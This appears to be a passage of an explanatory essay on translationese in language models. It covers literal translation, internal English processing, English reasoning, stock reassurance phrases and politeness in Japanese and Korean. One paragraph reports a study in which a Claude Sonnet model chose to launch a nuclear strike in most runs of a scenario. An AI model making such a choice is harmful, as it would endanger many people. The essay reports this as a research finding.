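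The annotators found the test-set translations literal at rates not far below GPT-4's, even though these translations serve as models of good work. The comparison is rough because the examples are single sentences, and one marked phrase can easily make up a fifth of a sentence.

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 31,621 such pairs in three versions:

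- the original translations
- fresh translations by GPT-4, as a control for the benefit of learning from a stronger model
- the original translations after GPT-4 had polished them

Three translators ranked the output of the resulting Llama models from 1 (most natural) to 3. For translation into Chinese, the model trained on polished examples had an average rank of 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on the original examples and 2.2 for the one trained on GPT-4's fresh translations. For translation into English, the averages were 1.7, 2.3 and 2.0. Training on GPT-4's translations helped little, so the gain came from the polishing rather than from copying a better model. Automatic estimates of accuracy also rose slightly, from 80.0 to 81.8 for Llama's translations into Chinese. Dropping the least natural fifth of the original pairs, without rewriting any, also improved naturalness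 and accuracy.

This is good evidence that the style of the examples affects the style of the translations. It is less clear that the translations always sounded more native. Li and colleagues also measured naturalness by perplexity, which fell by nearly 8 points on average in both directions, and by similar amounts in tests from English into Czech, German and Russian. But perplexity correlated only weakly with the translators' markings (0.34 for Chinese and 0.21 for English), and it also falls when text becomes more conventional.

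In one of their own examples, a German advertisement calls an amplifier's authenticity "absolutely impressive". The model trained on the original pairs garbled the verb into "wait with an authenticity". The model trained on polished pairs wrote that the amplifiers "deliver a level of authenticity that is truly astounding", which is fluent but sounds like a chatbot. In another example, about slugs, the German names Indian runner ducks as their predators. The first model correctly wrote "Indian runners", but the second wrote "the Indian land tortoise". Average accuracy scores rose, so the tortoise error may be an isolated slip, but having a chat model rewrite the training examples can replace translationese with assistant style. Guo and colleagues avoided this in their Chinese experiment by using human writing as the example to follow.

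Li and colleagues didn't test whether pretraining or reinforcement learning adds to the effect, and they left out models that reason at length before answering.

### Newer models

In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) included reasoning models and many more languages. They had six recent open models translate 960 English passages into 54 languages and compared the results with professional translations. They scored literalness from 0 (free) to 1 (literal) by combining six automatic measures, such as how closely the sequence of parts of speech follows the source and how many words have a direct counterpart.

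Newer models still translate more literally than professionals, but the best of them only slightly. The human translations scored 0.582, while the larger version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.594 and the smaller scored between 0.603 and 0.613. Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored between 0.611 and 0.623, about the same as two dedicated translation systems from 2022. Reasoning before the answer made no significant difference for Qwen 3 or the larger Gemma.

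Marmonier and colleagues also asked the models to improve their translations several times in a row, and every model became less literal over successive attempts. By the fifth attempt, both Gemma models were freer than the human translators, at 0.525 to 0.535. The freer translations weren't necessarily better, since the larger Gemma's score on an automatic measure of translation errors got worse over the same five attempts. As with GPT-4's polishing, the models could produce freer phrasing but hadn't done so when simply asked to translate. All the source texts were English, so the experiment can't show whether English influences translations more than other source languages do.

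In *Decoding Machine Translationese in English-Chinese News*, Kong and Macken (2025) trained classifiers that could tell original Chinese news articles from machine translations of English news almost perfectly. Translations by language models had a more varied vocabulary than those by older translation systems but were about as easy to identify. They found no significant difference between models from Chinese companies and foreign ones. If a shortage of Chinese training data were the main cause of literal translation, the Chinese companies' models should have had an advantage.

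### From translation to free writing

Most people who complain about a chatbot's Swedish or Chinese haven't asked it to translate anything. In a translation task, the English sentence is in the prompt, and the models have learned from examples in which the answer follows the source closely. Neither applies to an email written from scratch. With the Swedish subtitles, the models' preference for literal phrasing largely disappeared without the English line. Valentini and colleagues' detector also rated Gemini's German as much less like a translation when it wrote freely than when it translated. Percentages from translation tests are therefore closer to an upper limit on literal phrasing in free writing than to an estimate of it.

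Translation experiments show that models often use a literal phrase when they could produce a natural one, and that changing the training examples changes the output. Whether the second finding applies to free writing depends on the fine-tuning examples for ordinary requests, which in smaller languages are often translations too.

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, tested this in Norwegian with free answers instead of translations. They started with a model already trained on a great deal of Norwegian text and turned it into an assistant in two ways. They machine-translated No Robots, an English collection of requests and answers, and trained one version to reproduce the Norwegian answers. The other version first trained on 1,000 English conversations to learn the chat format, then received only the translated requests. It wrote eight answers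 to each request, another model graded them, and training made the better ones more probable. The grades covered qualities such as correctness, safety and brevity, and did not target fluency.

Five native speakers compared the versions' answers for fluency and, in 67.5% of comparisons, preferred the version that had never trained on translated answers. In further tests, even small amounts of translated answers reduced fluency. The grader's Norwegian was not fluent, but this apparently did no harm because the model learned only from sentences it had written itself.

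This is the most direct evidence that translated examples make free writing less fluent, but the two versions differed in more than translation. One learned by imitating someone else's text and the other by refining its own, and imitating answers by native Norwegian writers might also have reduced fluency somewhat. Samuel and colleagues couldn't test this because no collection of such answers exists in Norwegian.

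## Whether models work in English internally

Stiff Norwegian or Swedish may come from translated training examples. It may also come from the model processing text in an English-centred way, which better training examples could not fully fix. Researchers test this second explanation by examining what a model computes between reading a prompt and producing the next word.

### Decoding a model halfway

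A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (80 in the largest Llama 2 model), and each layer adds something to it:

vector after layer *j* = vector after layer *j* − 1 + what layer *j* adds

Each layer's addition also depends on the vectors of the earlier tokens, which is how the model uses context. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final vector, number by number, with that token's stored output vector and adding up the products. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

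The vector has the same length after every layer, so this last step also works on a vector from an intermediate layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020 as the "logit lens" (logits are the raw scores). It gives the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how it works and where it can mislead. The first number stands for the concept of a flower, and the second stands for language, positive for Chinese and negative for English. The Chinese word for flower is *huā*.

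| Word | Output vector | Score, middle vector (2, 0) | Probability | Score, final vector (2, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | (3, −1) | 6 | 88% | 4 | 0.2% |
| *huā* | (2, 3) | 4 | 12% | 10 | 99.8% |

The middle vector has a language value of zero, so it is neither English nor Chinese. The logit lens still decodes it as "flower", because the lens can only return words and the English word lies closer to the concept than the Chinese one. Decoding English words from the middle layers therefore doesn't prove that the model is using English there.

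### The French flower in Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, which Meta trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They needed prompts whose next word was obvious and belonged to only one language. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese equivalents, such as *neige* and *xuě* ("snow"), then gives *fleur* and stops where the Chinese word should begin. The prompt contains no English, so any English in the middle layers comes from the model.

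In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence, such as the name of the thing people use to play soccer and basketball. The tests covered 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. In the largest model, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Most probable next word according to the logit lens |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | None, as the probability is spread over thousands of tokens |
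| 41–70 | The English word ("flower") |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word (*huā*) |

The uncertainty drops abruptly at layer 40, from about 14 bits to one or two. Fourteen bits is equivalent to choosing among some 16,000 equally likely tokens, out of the model's 32,000, and one or two bits to choosing among two to four. The smaller Llama 2 models behaved in much the same way.

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, and that English words lie nearest to these concepts because the model has read so much English. The invented vector above follows the same idea. The researchers did not conclude that the model translates into English and back. They also measured how closely the vectors point towards any words at all. Up to about layer 70, the figure was only around 20% of that for a typical output vector, and it rose to 30% at the end. Much of a middle vector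 must therefore hold information that the logit lens can't decode, such as the context and the target language.

Part of the detour through English may come from how the model splits words into tokens. When Llama 2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English or ahead of it. In French, German and Russian, English came first even in this task. Every Chinese test word was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

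### Nouns and verbs more than articles

Tests on single words can't show what happens in running text. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the decoded layers. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its layers before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English equivalent appeared before the grammatical words *du* and *le*.

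Nouns and verbs often passed through English in all four models. Prepositions and articles seldom did in Llama or in Aya 23, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. For Mandarin, 71% of all words passed through English in Google's Gemma 2, which had the least multilingual training of the four, compared with 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, which had the most. Words with the same spelling in both languages, such as Dutch *water*, can't be assigned to either, so Schut and colleagues marked them separately.

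In one of their examples, Llama was continuing the Dutch words *Ze telen hun eigen* ("They grow their own"), and "growing" appeared in its layers several tokens before it wrote *kweken* ("grow"). They suggest that the model may also choose words in advance in English. This would matter because planning in English could bring English word order with it. But the prompt already contained *telen*, which also means "grow", so "growing" may just be a trace of that word.

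The logit lens only observes, so Schut and colleagues also intervened. They built steering vectors, which push a model towards a topic while it writes. To get more "love" into the text, for example, they subtract the vector for "hate" from the vector for "love" and add a multiple of the difference to a middle layer:

new vector = old vector + γ × (vector for "love" − vector for "hate")

The number γ sets the strength of the steering. They tested 72 target words in five languages, using ten sentences per word and language to build the vectors and ten prompts to test them. They counted steering as successful if the output contained the target word and stayed coherent. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors built from the output language when the model was writing in French or Mandarin. They argue that if the models stored concepts in a language-neutral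 form, every language should have worked about equally well.

English vectors may instead work better because these models process English best, so ten English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a concept than ten Dutch ones. This could happen even if the concept itself were not tied to any language.

The difference between word classes matters for translationese because translation detectors rely heavily on function words, which mostly bypass English in Llama and Aya. Passing nouns and verbs through English could explain literal word choice, such as using the Swedish dictionary equivalent of "enjoy" instead of the natural phrase, but it is a poor explanation for German text that uses *auch* too rarely.

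### Concepts that several languages share

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a model stores a concept separately from the language. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one asking it to translate "book" from German into Italian and the other "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the vector at the last token of the "book" prompt into the same layer of the "lemon" run and recorded the model's answer.

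| Layer where they copied the vector | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had happened |
| 12–16 | *Limone*, "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | *Libro*, "book" in Italian |

The copied vector changed the answer's language in earlier layers than it changed the concept. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, and one can change without the other.

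They then averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in several languages and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese run. The model translated better than before, whereas the average should have been a useless mixture if every language had its own version of the concept. The finding held in other models, including Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens provides, because it shows what the model uses and not only what a researcher can decode. But the shared concept could still lean towards English, since the average of several vectors near English is also near English.

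Anthropic reached a similar view in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced its features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable. The same core features for smallness and opposites were active in all three languages and led to a feature for largeness, while separate features determined the output language. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question.

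They still describe English as the default. The features for "large" link more directly to the English word, while other languages depend more on additional features. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 substantially influenced the answer in all three. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the opposites task in Llama 3.1 8B. Concept neurons were in the early and middle layers, while language-specific neurons peaked in the last layers.

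These models all learned mostly from English, so they can't show whether shared concepts depend on it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models of their own on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. One more model had no English at all. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

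score = −(sum over languages of *p* × log *p*) / log 5

Here *p* is a language's share of the text samples in which the feature is active. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, one active in a single language scores 0, and one split evenly between two scores 0.43. In every mixture, the middle layers had the highest scores and the first and last layers the lowest. The model without English showed the same pattern.

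So the shared middle layers don't depend on English. But the score measures how widely languages share a feature, not which language it favours. A feature like Anthropic's "large" could score close to 1 and still be tied most directly to the English word. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that a model dominated by English may lean towards it.

They also found that the circuits for determiners, such as articles, stay largely specific to one language, as Schut and colleagues did. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use the same internal circuit for grammatical processes common to English and Chinese. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traced subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families. The circuits partly overlapped, most readily where two languages perform the same operation.

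This would fit the suggestion by Valentini and colleagues that German and Spanish show more interference because they resemble English. A circuit learned mainly from English could carry English habits into languages with similar grammar and have less effect on others. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also reports that models' internal states for languages with a lot of training text are the most similar to those for English. Neither finding shows that the overlap changes what the models write.

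### Three probes, three answers

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) examined how much of the apparent English inside models comes from the probing method. They applied three probes to the same vectors in up to 12 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 27 languages.

| Probe | How it assigns a language to a middle vector |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Decodes the vector into words and checks their language |
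| Tuned lens | First applies a learned adjustment that makes the vector resemble the final one, then decodes it |
| Cluster model | Compares the vector with the typical vectors of each language at that layer |

The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the tuned lens or the cluster model did. The tuned lens favoured the language of the task, but Wendler and colleagues had avoided it because it learns to predict the final output and so can erase a real English stage. The cluster model also leaned towards the language of the prompt. In Llama 3.1, it already favoured that language in layers where the logit lens still showed a strong English signal.

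The results don't contradict one another, since a vector can lie among the Chinese vectors and still decode as an English word. But nobody can observe the "true" internal language, so Bayazit and colleagues can't determine which probe is right. Anyone who claims that a model works in English therefore has to say which probe shows it.

When the researchers decoded the vectors into words, the English signal was weaker in models with more multilingual training. English competed strongly in Llama 2, less in Aya 23 and least in the Swiss multilingual model Apertus. The cluster model showed no such steady trend. It assigned many prompts to English for a stretch of layers in Aya 23, but in OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, it seldom assigned a prompt with confidence to any language other than the prompt's own. Instruction tuning made little difference, although Bayazit and colleagues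 had expected it to increase the share of English. This suggests that a shift towards English in the middle layers did not cause the loss of natural phrasing that Kunz measured after fine-tuning a Swedish model, although the models were different.

### Reasoning in English before answering

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Much of this reasoning, which can be read without a probe, is in English whatever the language of the question. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, found that on tests written in Japanese, the reasoning of Qwen 3 8B contained some Japanese in 33% to 43% of cases, depending on the test. Models can also write out an English version when translating between two other languages. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that did this when asked to translate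 from Irish into Chinese, and warns that proverbs and idioms may lose their meaning in the process.

Models usually give more correct answers when they reason in English. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question, using mathematical word problems and hard science questions. Accuracy was generally higher in English, and the gap was larger for harder tasks and for languages with less training text. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) likewise found that controlling the language of the reasoning lowers accuracy. In *MET* (2026), a prompt that forced a small Qwen model to reason in the user's language lowered its score on a moral reasoning test by 2.17 points on average.

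The advantage seems to lie partly in the English text itself. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that a model usually answered more accurately when given Swahili or Telugu reasoning translated into English than when given the original.

Working through English also causes errors. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to identify wrong answers caused by mistranslating the question into English. In the mathematics test, these made up 77% of the wrong answers in languages with little training text and 30% in languages with a lot.

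Cohere and the Korean company LG CNS built a product that reasons in English before answering in Korean. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes the 111-billion-parameter model, LuckyStar. An early version solved 69.3% of a set of competition problems posed in Korean when it reasoned in English, and 50.9% when it reasoned in Korean. The developers first tried machine-translating 30% of the English reasoning examples into Korean, with 30 Korean annotators reviewing samples. The translated examples helped little, probably because the reasoning in them was unnatural. The developers then trained the model on 20,000 Korean requests, each with English reasoning and a Korean answer.

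English also appeared in the final answers, not just the reasoning. When the developers began rewarding correct answers, 12.2% of the final answers to Korean requests were in the wrong language. They subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each such answer, and after 200 training steps the share fell to 0.8%.

The language a model reasons in can also change the content of its answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model given an English scenario decided to launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without the instruction to reason in English, the launch rate was 40%, so part of the gap comes from the instruction rather than the language.

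Reasoning in the local language doesn't guarantee a better fit with local culture. Jinnai trained a model to reason only in Japanese, and it scored 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, while the original model scored 97.9%. The extra training was mostly mathematics, code and logic, and the score also fell on a moral test translated from English, so the drop probably has little to do with Japanese.

These results concern the content of the model's answers, and there is much less evidence on how natural the answers sound. LuckyStar scored almost the same as the model it was built on in Korean tests of instruction following and conversation, but both tests were translated from English and neither measured natural phrasing.

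Two findings suggest that reasoning in English could make a model's output in other languages more like English. Guo and colleagues found that an English request moved a model's Chinese further from human Chinese. Kunz and colleagues found that models were more likely to prefer literal Swedish when the English sentence was in the prompt. English reasoning also adds English text to the model's context, sometimes including a draft of the answer. But when Marmonier and colleagues let two models reason before translating, the translations did not become significantly more or less literal. The prompts in that experiment already contained English, so a little more of it may not have mattered.

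A simple experiment could settle this. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) controls the reasoning language by starting the model's reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". The paper's questions and answers are in English. With German questions and answers, the same method would produce two sets of German texts from one model, one written after English reasoning and one after German reasoning. Native speakers and a translation detector could compare them.

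### From English inside to English structures outside

None of the experiments described here shows that English in the middle layers causes English structures in the output. Wendler and colleagues left the effect on a model's behaviour to future work, and two years later Bayazit and colleagues left open whether their probes predict failures in generated text. Schut and colleagues attribute weaker fluency in other languages to English-centred processing, but they measured which words appear inside the models and how well steering works, not how natural the sentences are.

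The Japanese-trained Swallow models come closest to showing a link between a model's internal language and how it handles Japanese. Schut and colleagues cite research in which a Swallow model's internal representations leaned towards Japanese. A Swallow model also had the lowest failure rate on Japanese sentence pairs of the 39 models that Nakai and colleagues tested. Both findings are what the English-centred explanation predicts, but the additional Japanese text could have caused each of them separately.

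Kunz's small Swedish models are evidence against a simple version of the explanation, since the one trained on English first did better. But it was also trained on more text in total, which may have outweighed any harm from English.

To show a causal link, researchers would have to change only the English inside a model. They could use a steering vector like those of Schut and colleagues to weaken the English component of an open model's middle layers while it writes German articles. Internal English would be a cause if the frequency of *auch* and the mix of sentence openings moved towards those of German journalists, and if removing a French component of the same size had less effect. The French comparison is needed because any disturbance might change the style.

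Training experiments could separate this cause from translated training data. Researchers would train several models on the same amount of German text known to be original and vary only the amount of English. If the models with more English wrote more like translators, imitation of translated German could not be the reason. Harrasse and colleagues have already released models trained on different shares of English, but the German in their training data comes either from the web, where some of it is probably translated, or from a collection of children's stories translated from English.

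## Politeness, reassurance and stock phrases in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Persian

ChatGPT's Chinese answers often offer emotional support with the sentence 我会稳稳地接住你 (*wǒ huì wěnwěn de jiēzhù nǐ*), literally "I will catch you steadily". Zeyi Yang reported on this in *Wired* in May 2026. Wilkins summarises the report in *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese* and adds that Chinese users find the line irritating. Some have drawn ChatGPT as a giant airbag waiting under a falling person.

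The sentence is grammatical and all its words are Chinese, so the complaint is about pragmatics. An explainer on the Chinese web portal 中华网, *网络流行语稳稳地接住你是什么梗* (2026), reports that users received it after asking a maths question, requesting a work plan or correcting the model's mistake. It also gives a longer version, roughly "I'm right here, not dodging, not hiding, not fleeing, steadily catching you".

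### "I've got you", or a phrase that training rewarded

The explainer traces the sentence to the English "I've got you", which the model supposedly translated literally and then padded. The two share an image, since someone catching a falling person might well say "I've got you". But the Chinese is not a word-for-word copy, as the Swedish *stackars lilla sak* is, because "got" doesn't mean "catch" by itself and nothing in the English corresponds to *wěnwěn de*, "steadily".

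The model also did not need to translate the phrase. According to 中华网, Chinese counsellors, novelists and scriptwriters already used "catch you steadily" for accepting another person's distress. Modern psychotherapy came to China largely from the West, and therapists who write in English talk of "holding" a patient's feelings, so Chinese counsellors may have borrowed the image long before chatbots. In that case the phrase has a foreign origin, but the model learned it from Chinese text.

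Another of ChatGPT's Chinese habits can't come from English. Wilkins reports that it sometimes produces 砍一刀 (*kǎn yī dāo*), "cut it once", a slogan the shopping platform Pinduoduo uses to urge customers to get a price cut. Readers find this as odd as the line about catching, although it comes from Chinese advertising. ChatGPT's use of the slogan doesn't prove that training rewarded it, because the model could have picked it up from Chinese web pages full of Pinduoduo messages. But it does show that not every strange phrase is a translation.

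The rival explanation is that training makes models overuse phrases that raters like. The explainer suggests that answers that soothed the user got high scores in training, so the model learned to soothe everyone. Wilkins passes on a similar account from *Wired* under the name "mode collapse", a trained model's tendency to fall back on the same few forms. Raters prefer familiar phrases, and a warm sentence may deserve its good rating each time. Max Spero, who runs the AI-text detection company Pangram, told *Wired* that developers have no way to teach a model that good wording stops being good after ten uses.

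OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents how this can happen, though with English words. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

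OpenAI compared training answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy instruction, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks later training can reinforce such a tic when developers reuse the model's own answers as examples, and it found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5.

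Text from other models fits the same account. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes two collections of model-written text, one English and one Czech, built to match standard collections of human writing. In the English one, "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words. The phrase appears mainly in text from instruction-tuned models and is rare or absent in text from base models, which have only been pretrained. The paper suggests that formulas pass from one model to the next because developers often tune models on examples written by other models. The Czech model text is also much more formulaic than human Czech, although part of the excess comes from Gemini models that got stuck in loops, in one text repeating *proti* ("against") over and over.

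Fine-tuning is therefore the more likely reason that ChatGPT uses the Chinese sentence so often. The wording may still come from English, but the only evidence is a resemblance. Both explanations could hold if training rewarded "I've got you" and similar reassurance in English conversations and the habit of reassuring carried over into Chinese. OpenAI showed that a rewarded habit spreads to other instructions, but not that it spreads to other languages. It could compare the reward scores of Chinese answers with and without *jiēzhù* in the same way, but outsiders don't have those scores.

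### English images in Chinese prose

Chatbots use the verb *jiēzhù* ("catch") in another way in Chinese, and here the case for English influence is stronger. The essay *Where the "AI Flavor" in Chinese Writing Actually Comes From* quotes a model telling a user that it had "caught" all three of their comments. English speakers can "catch" a point or a meaning as well as a ball, but a Chinese writer would normally have "received" the comments or "noted them down".

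The essay collects other verbs and adjectives that describe thinking as physical action, such as a "sharper" version of an argument, a claim made "harder", and costs that don't "blow up". It argues that these images sound natural in English but out of place in Chinese. It also objects to abstract subjects followed by a verdict, as in "the engineering reality is uglier than these numbers". It says English readers expect details to follow, while Chinese readers feel that the sentence has just stopped.

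Some of the essay's other examples are weaker evidence of English influence. Chatbots often announce a judgement before giving the content, as in "The answer is clear:". The essay notes that critics of English prose have attacked the same formula for years, so it may come from assistant style rather than from English. The essay also criticises English words left untranslated, such as "context" and "cache", but acknowledges that Chinese engineers understand them easily.

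The essay's test for English influence is to translate a Chinese sentence back into English and see whether it fits. Many natural Chinese sentences would also fit, and a critic looking for English influence will tend to find it. The examples come from one person's conversations, mostly about software. Counting how often "caught your feedback" appears in messages between Chinese colleagues would be a fairer check.

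Programmers have found more specific cases. Jay (2026), in *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不* (roughly, "Does any AI still talk like a human?"), complains about the progress reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable and other models write after a coding task. Other users traced one phrase, *dān tuǐ yǎhuǒ* ("single leg misfires"), to "one leg is dead", because English-speaking programmers call each of two parallel or backup routes a leg. *Yǎhuǒ* is ordinary Chinese for a gun failing to fire, so only "leg" comes from English, but readers who don't know the English usage can't tell what it refers to. Jay was also baffled by something that "always loves to bite people", which probably comes from English-speaking programmers' warning that a neglected bug will "bite" someone.

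These look like real calques, but they appear in clipped technical reports, and the clipping is a separate problem. An English report made of fragments like "15/15 green, one leg dead" would puzzle most English readers too. Jay compares the style to classical Chinese, the highly compressed written language of imperial China, and begs developers to chase fewer coding benchmarks.

### A century of Europeanised Chinese

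Chinese readers complained about foreign-sounding prose long before chatbots existed. After the May Fourth Movement of 1919, a campaign for cultural and political renewal, writers replaced classical Chinese with a written form of the spoken language and translated many Western works, chiefly from English. Linguists call the resulting changes Europeanisation, and three of them are easy to see.

| Feature | Older usage | Europeanised usage |
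|---|---|---|
| "Although" and "if" | After the subject: *tā suīrán lèi* ("he although tired") | Before the subject: *suīrán tā lèi* ("although he tired") |
| Passive with *bèi* | Mostly for misfortunes: *tā bèi dǎ le* ("he was beaten") | Also for neutral or good events: *tā bèi xuǎn wéi zhǔxí* ("he was elected chairman") |
| Third-person pronoun *tā* | One written character for "he", "she" and "it" | Separate characters for each, all still pronounced *tā* |

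*A corpus study of a neglected Europeanized Chinese structure* (2016) documents how the position of the connectives changed, and *The Europeanization of Modern Written Chinese* (2011) traces the pronouns over a hundred years.

Linguists disagree about how much European languages changed Chinese grammar. In *Language change in 20th century written Chinese*, Cordes contrasts Wang Li, who in the 1940s considered the Europeanisation of grammar a major event, with Alain Peyraube, who wrote in 2000 that grammar had stayed "remarkably stable" while the rest of the language changed. Writers also disagreed about whether the influence was welcome. The novelist Lu Xun wanted translations of Western books to keep close to Western structures, while the essayist Wang Xiaobo later attacked translationese.

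A model that puts *suīrán* at the front of a sentence is following modern Chinese usage, which English helped to shape generations ago. A construction counts as new interference only if models use it more than present-day Chinese writers do, which is why Guo and colleagues compared models with current human text. Readers' dislike of a construction isn't enough to show interference, because earlier readers disliked constructions that are now normal.

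### Requests, refusals and face

Linguists who study pragmatics break conversation into speech acts, things people do by speaking, such as requesting, apologising or refusing. Every language has them, but the expected wording differs. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) groups the differences under politeness, directness and mitigation. "Send me the report" is a direct request, and "I was wondering whether the report is ready" makes the same request indirectly. Mitigation is wording that changes the force of a speech act, usually by softening it, such as "if you have a moment" or "I'm afraid".

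Speakers soften what they say to protect face, the public self-image that everyone tries to keep up. A refusal threatens the face of the person who asked, and an apology threatens the face of the person who makes it. An American employee who can't finish a report by five may answer "No" when asked if it will be ready. A Japanese colleague may answer *kanō desu*, "it is possible", and expect the listener to recognize the doubt. A literal English translation would read as a promise.

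Languages also have different ways of expressing politeness. An American can open an e-mail to a manager with "Dear John", while a Japanese writer would add an honorific such as *-san* or *-sama* to the surname and might use *keigo*, a system of respectful forms, throughout. A model that copies the American opening into Japanese produces pragmatic interference, even when each word is correct.

### American e-mails in Japanese

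Tenzer and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4.5 adapts such wording when it translates. They took five real e-mails by American employees, covering tasks such as asking for a longer deadline, and had the model translate them into Japanese under three instructions:

- translate the e-mail, with no further guidance
- translate it for a Japanese colleague
- translate it following an explicit description of Japanese business norms

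They then used the same scheme to label how each version and each English original opened, made its request and softened it. Fifty native Japanese speakers also rated the politeness, directness and formality of the translations and how likely they would be to do what the e-mail asked.

Tenzer and colleagues found that instructions tailored to a culture can make the output fit it better. GPT-4.5 evidently has some command of Japanese business style but doesn't always use it without being asked. Li and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4's Chinese became less literal and more natural when it was asked to polish its translation.

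The experiment gives less evidence about the cause. Tenzer and colleagues point to the dominance of English in the training data, to training that favours closeness to the source, and to models' tendency to follow the culture of the prompt's language. The design doesn't separate these explanations, and any translator given a blunt American e-mail starts from a blunt text. To test whether GPT-4.5 adds American manners itself, a researcher would have to look at Japanese e-mails that it wrote from a Japanese request.

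### Haggling in English and Korean

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, ran a Korean experiment in which the models wrote their own dialogue. Two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, one as seller and one as buyer, bargained over 12 second-hand goods and homes from American online listings, each with a private target price. The researchers varied the buyer's character (cooperative, neutral or headstrong) and whether the seller urgently needed cash, and ran every combination three times in each language. They dropped two failed runs, which left 430 negotiations.

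Another model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash, marked every turn in the transcripts that threatened the other side's face, such as a rejection or counter-offer, and noted whether the speaker softened it.

| Measure | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' turns that threatened face | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| Share of those turns that buyers softened | 44.9% | 51.6% |
| Sellers' turns that threatened face | 86.8% | 89.9% |
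| Share of those turns that sellers softened | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 52.5% | 77.3% |

The Korean sellers softened their refusals three times as often as the English sellers and settled for lower prices. On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target price and 1 is the seller's, the average agreed price was 0.26 in Korean and 0.51 in English. If the buyer's target for a bicycle was $100 and the seller's was $200, those averages would be about $126 and $151. The price comparison is only rough, because the negotiations that ended in a deal were not the same ones in both languages.

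These rows differ, so Gemini isn't simply carrying English manners into Korean, and its behaviour depends on the language to some degree. Its translations of the listings also suggest this. When Gemini translated the 12 listings into Korean, it ended four of them with lines that weren't in the English, such as an invitation to message the seller. Eom and Khandwekar removed these lines because they would have made only the Korean listings sound warmer.

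But Korean output that differs from English doesn't necessarily match how Koreans negotiate. Nearly nine in ten face-threatening turns by the model's Korean sellers had no softening, and there are no human Korean negotiations to compare this with. Real Korean sellers may soften far more, in which case English could still be pulling the model towards bluntness, or they may soften about as little when haggling over a used phone.

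The politeness labels are also the least secure part of the study, because a model assigned them and the researchers only spot-checked them informally. Korean marks politeness in its verb endings, and the model may have counted some of these endings as softening. Eom and Khandwekar treat the labels as descriptive and don't claim that politeness caused the extra deals. The characters' instructions were also translated, so the Korean instruction to hold firm on the target price may have read as milder than the English one. When the researchers repeated the negotiations with Qwen3.7 Flash in both roles, the Korean runs again ended in deals more often than the English ones (48.6% against 34.7%), but they did not score these runs for politeness.

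### Persian ta'arof

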